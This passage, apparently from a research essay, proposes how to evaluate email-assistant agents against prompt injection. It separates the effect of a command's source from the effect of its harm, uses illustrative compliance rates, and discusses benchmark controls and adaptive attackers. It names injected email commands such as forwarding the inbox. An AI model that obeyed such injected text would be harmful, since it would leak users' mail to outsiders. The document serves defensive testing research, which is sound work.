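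| Command | Source rule | Danger rule | Relevance rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| The user asks for a reminder | Follows it | Follows it | Follows it |
| The email asks for a reminder | Ignores it | Follows it | Ignores it |
| The user asks to forward the inbox | Follows it | Refuses | Follows it |
| The email asks to forward the inbox | Ignores it | Refuses | Ignores it |
| The email asks for the summary as a numbered list | Ignores it | Follows it | Follows it |

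Most agent benchmarks test only the email's command to forward the inbox, on which all three rules keep the user safe.

Let $q(h, s)$ be the share of scenarios in which the model carries out a command with harm level $h$ from source $s$. The effect of the source at each level of harm is

$$G_h = q(h, \text{user}) - q(h, \text{email}),$$

and the effect of harm on injected commands is

$$D = q(\text{harmless}, \text{email}) - q(\text{harmful}, \text{email}).$$

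Under the source rule, $G_h$ is large at both levels and $D$ is close to zero. Under the danger rule, $G_h$ is close to zero and $D$ is large.

A real model would probably fall somewhere between them. Suppose, for illustration, that it carries out 98% of the user's harmless commands and 60% of her harmful ones, but 30% of the email's harmless commands and 2% of its harmful ones. A benchmark of only harmful injections would give an attack success rate of 2% and would not measure the 30%. The source effect is 68 percentage points for harmless commands and 58 for harmful ones, so the source of a command does affect whether this model follows it. But $D$ is 28 points, so harm avoidance also accounts for much of the model's apparent security.

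The four numbers can also show whether the model weighs a command's harm and its source separately. If harm reduced obedience by the same proportion for both sources, the email's harmful commands would succeed about $0.30 \times 0.60 / 0.98$, or 18%, of the time. A rate of 2% would mean that harm reduces obedience more when the command comes from an outsider, as it should in a sensible assistant.

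Every condition would need the same tools and the same scoring. Syed and Yasaei found that GPT-OSS 120B complied with 12% of malicious commands in the user's message when it had no tools and 37% when it had them, though the scoring also differed. The harmless and harmful commands should also require equally complicated tool calls, and people should check that the harmless ones are harmless.

Researchers would also need to decide what counts as the source. *SEAM* (2026) studied agents that operate a computer through its screen. A warning prevented more harmful actions when it was in the user's instruction than when the same sentence was in an email on the screen. A third version, in which the user quoted the email, showed that most of the difference came from where the sentence appeared and little from whose words it was. The study tested safety warnings rather than injections, but the mail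 assistant could face the same ambiguity if the user pasted the supplier's email into her own message.

Some controls should contain outside instructions that the assistant ought to follow, such as when the user has told it to do whatever an email asks. Otherwise, a model that ignored all outside text would get a perfect score. *AlignSentinel* (2026) is a partial precedent. Its test set includes tool responses with instructions that fit the intended task, responses with instructions that divert the model from it, and responses with no instructions.

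The comparison between sources can use plain, fixed wording, because users don't need to attack their own assistants. To compare harmless with harmful injections, researchers would run the same adaptive attacker with the same budget on both. They would have to check that the attacker model made real attempts equally often in both conditions. Hofer and colleagues found that models with safety training sometimes refuse to write injections, and such models would probably refuse more often when the goal was harmful. The target would then look more robust to harmful commands only because it had faced fewer real attacks. With 100 separate scenarios per condition and success rates near 34%, a difference of less than about 13 percentage points could easily be chance, though using the same scenarios in both conditions would make smaller differences detectable.
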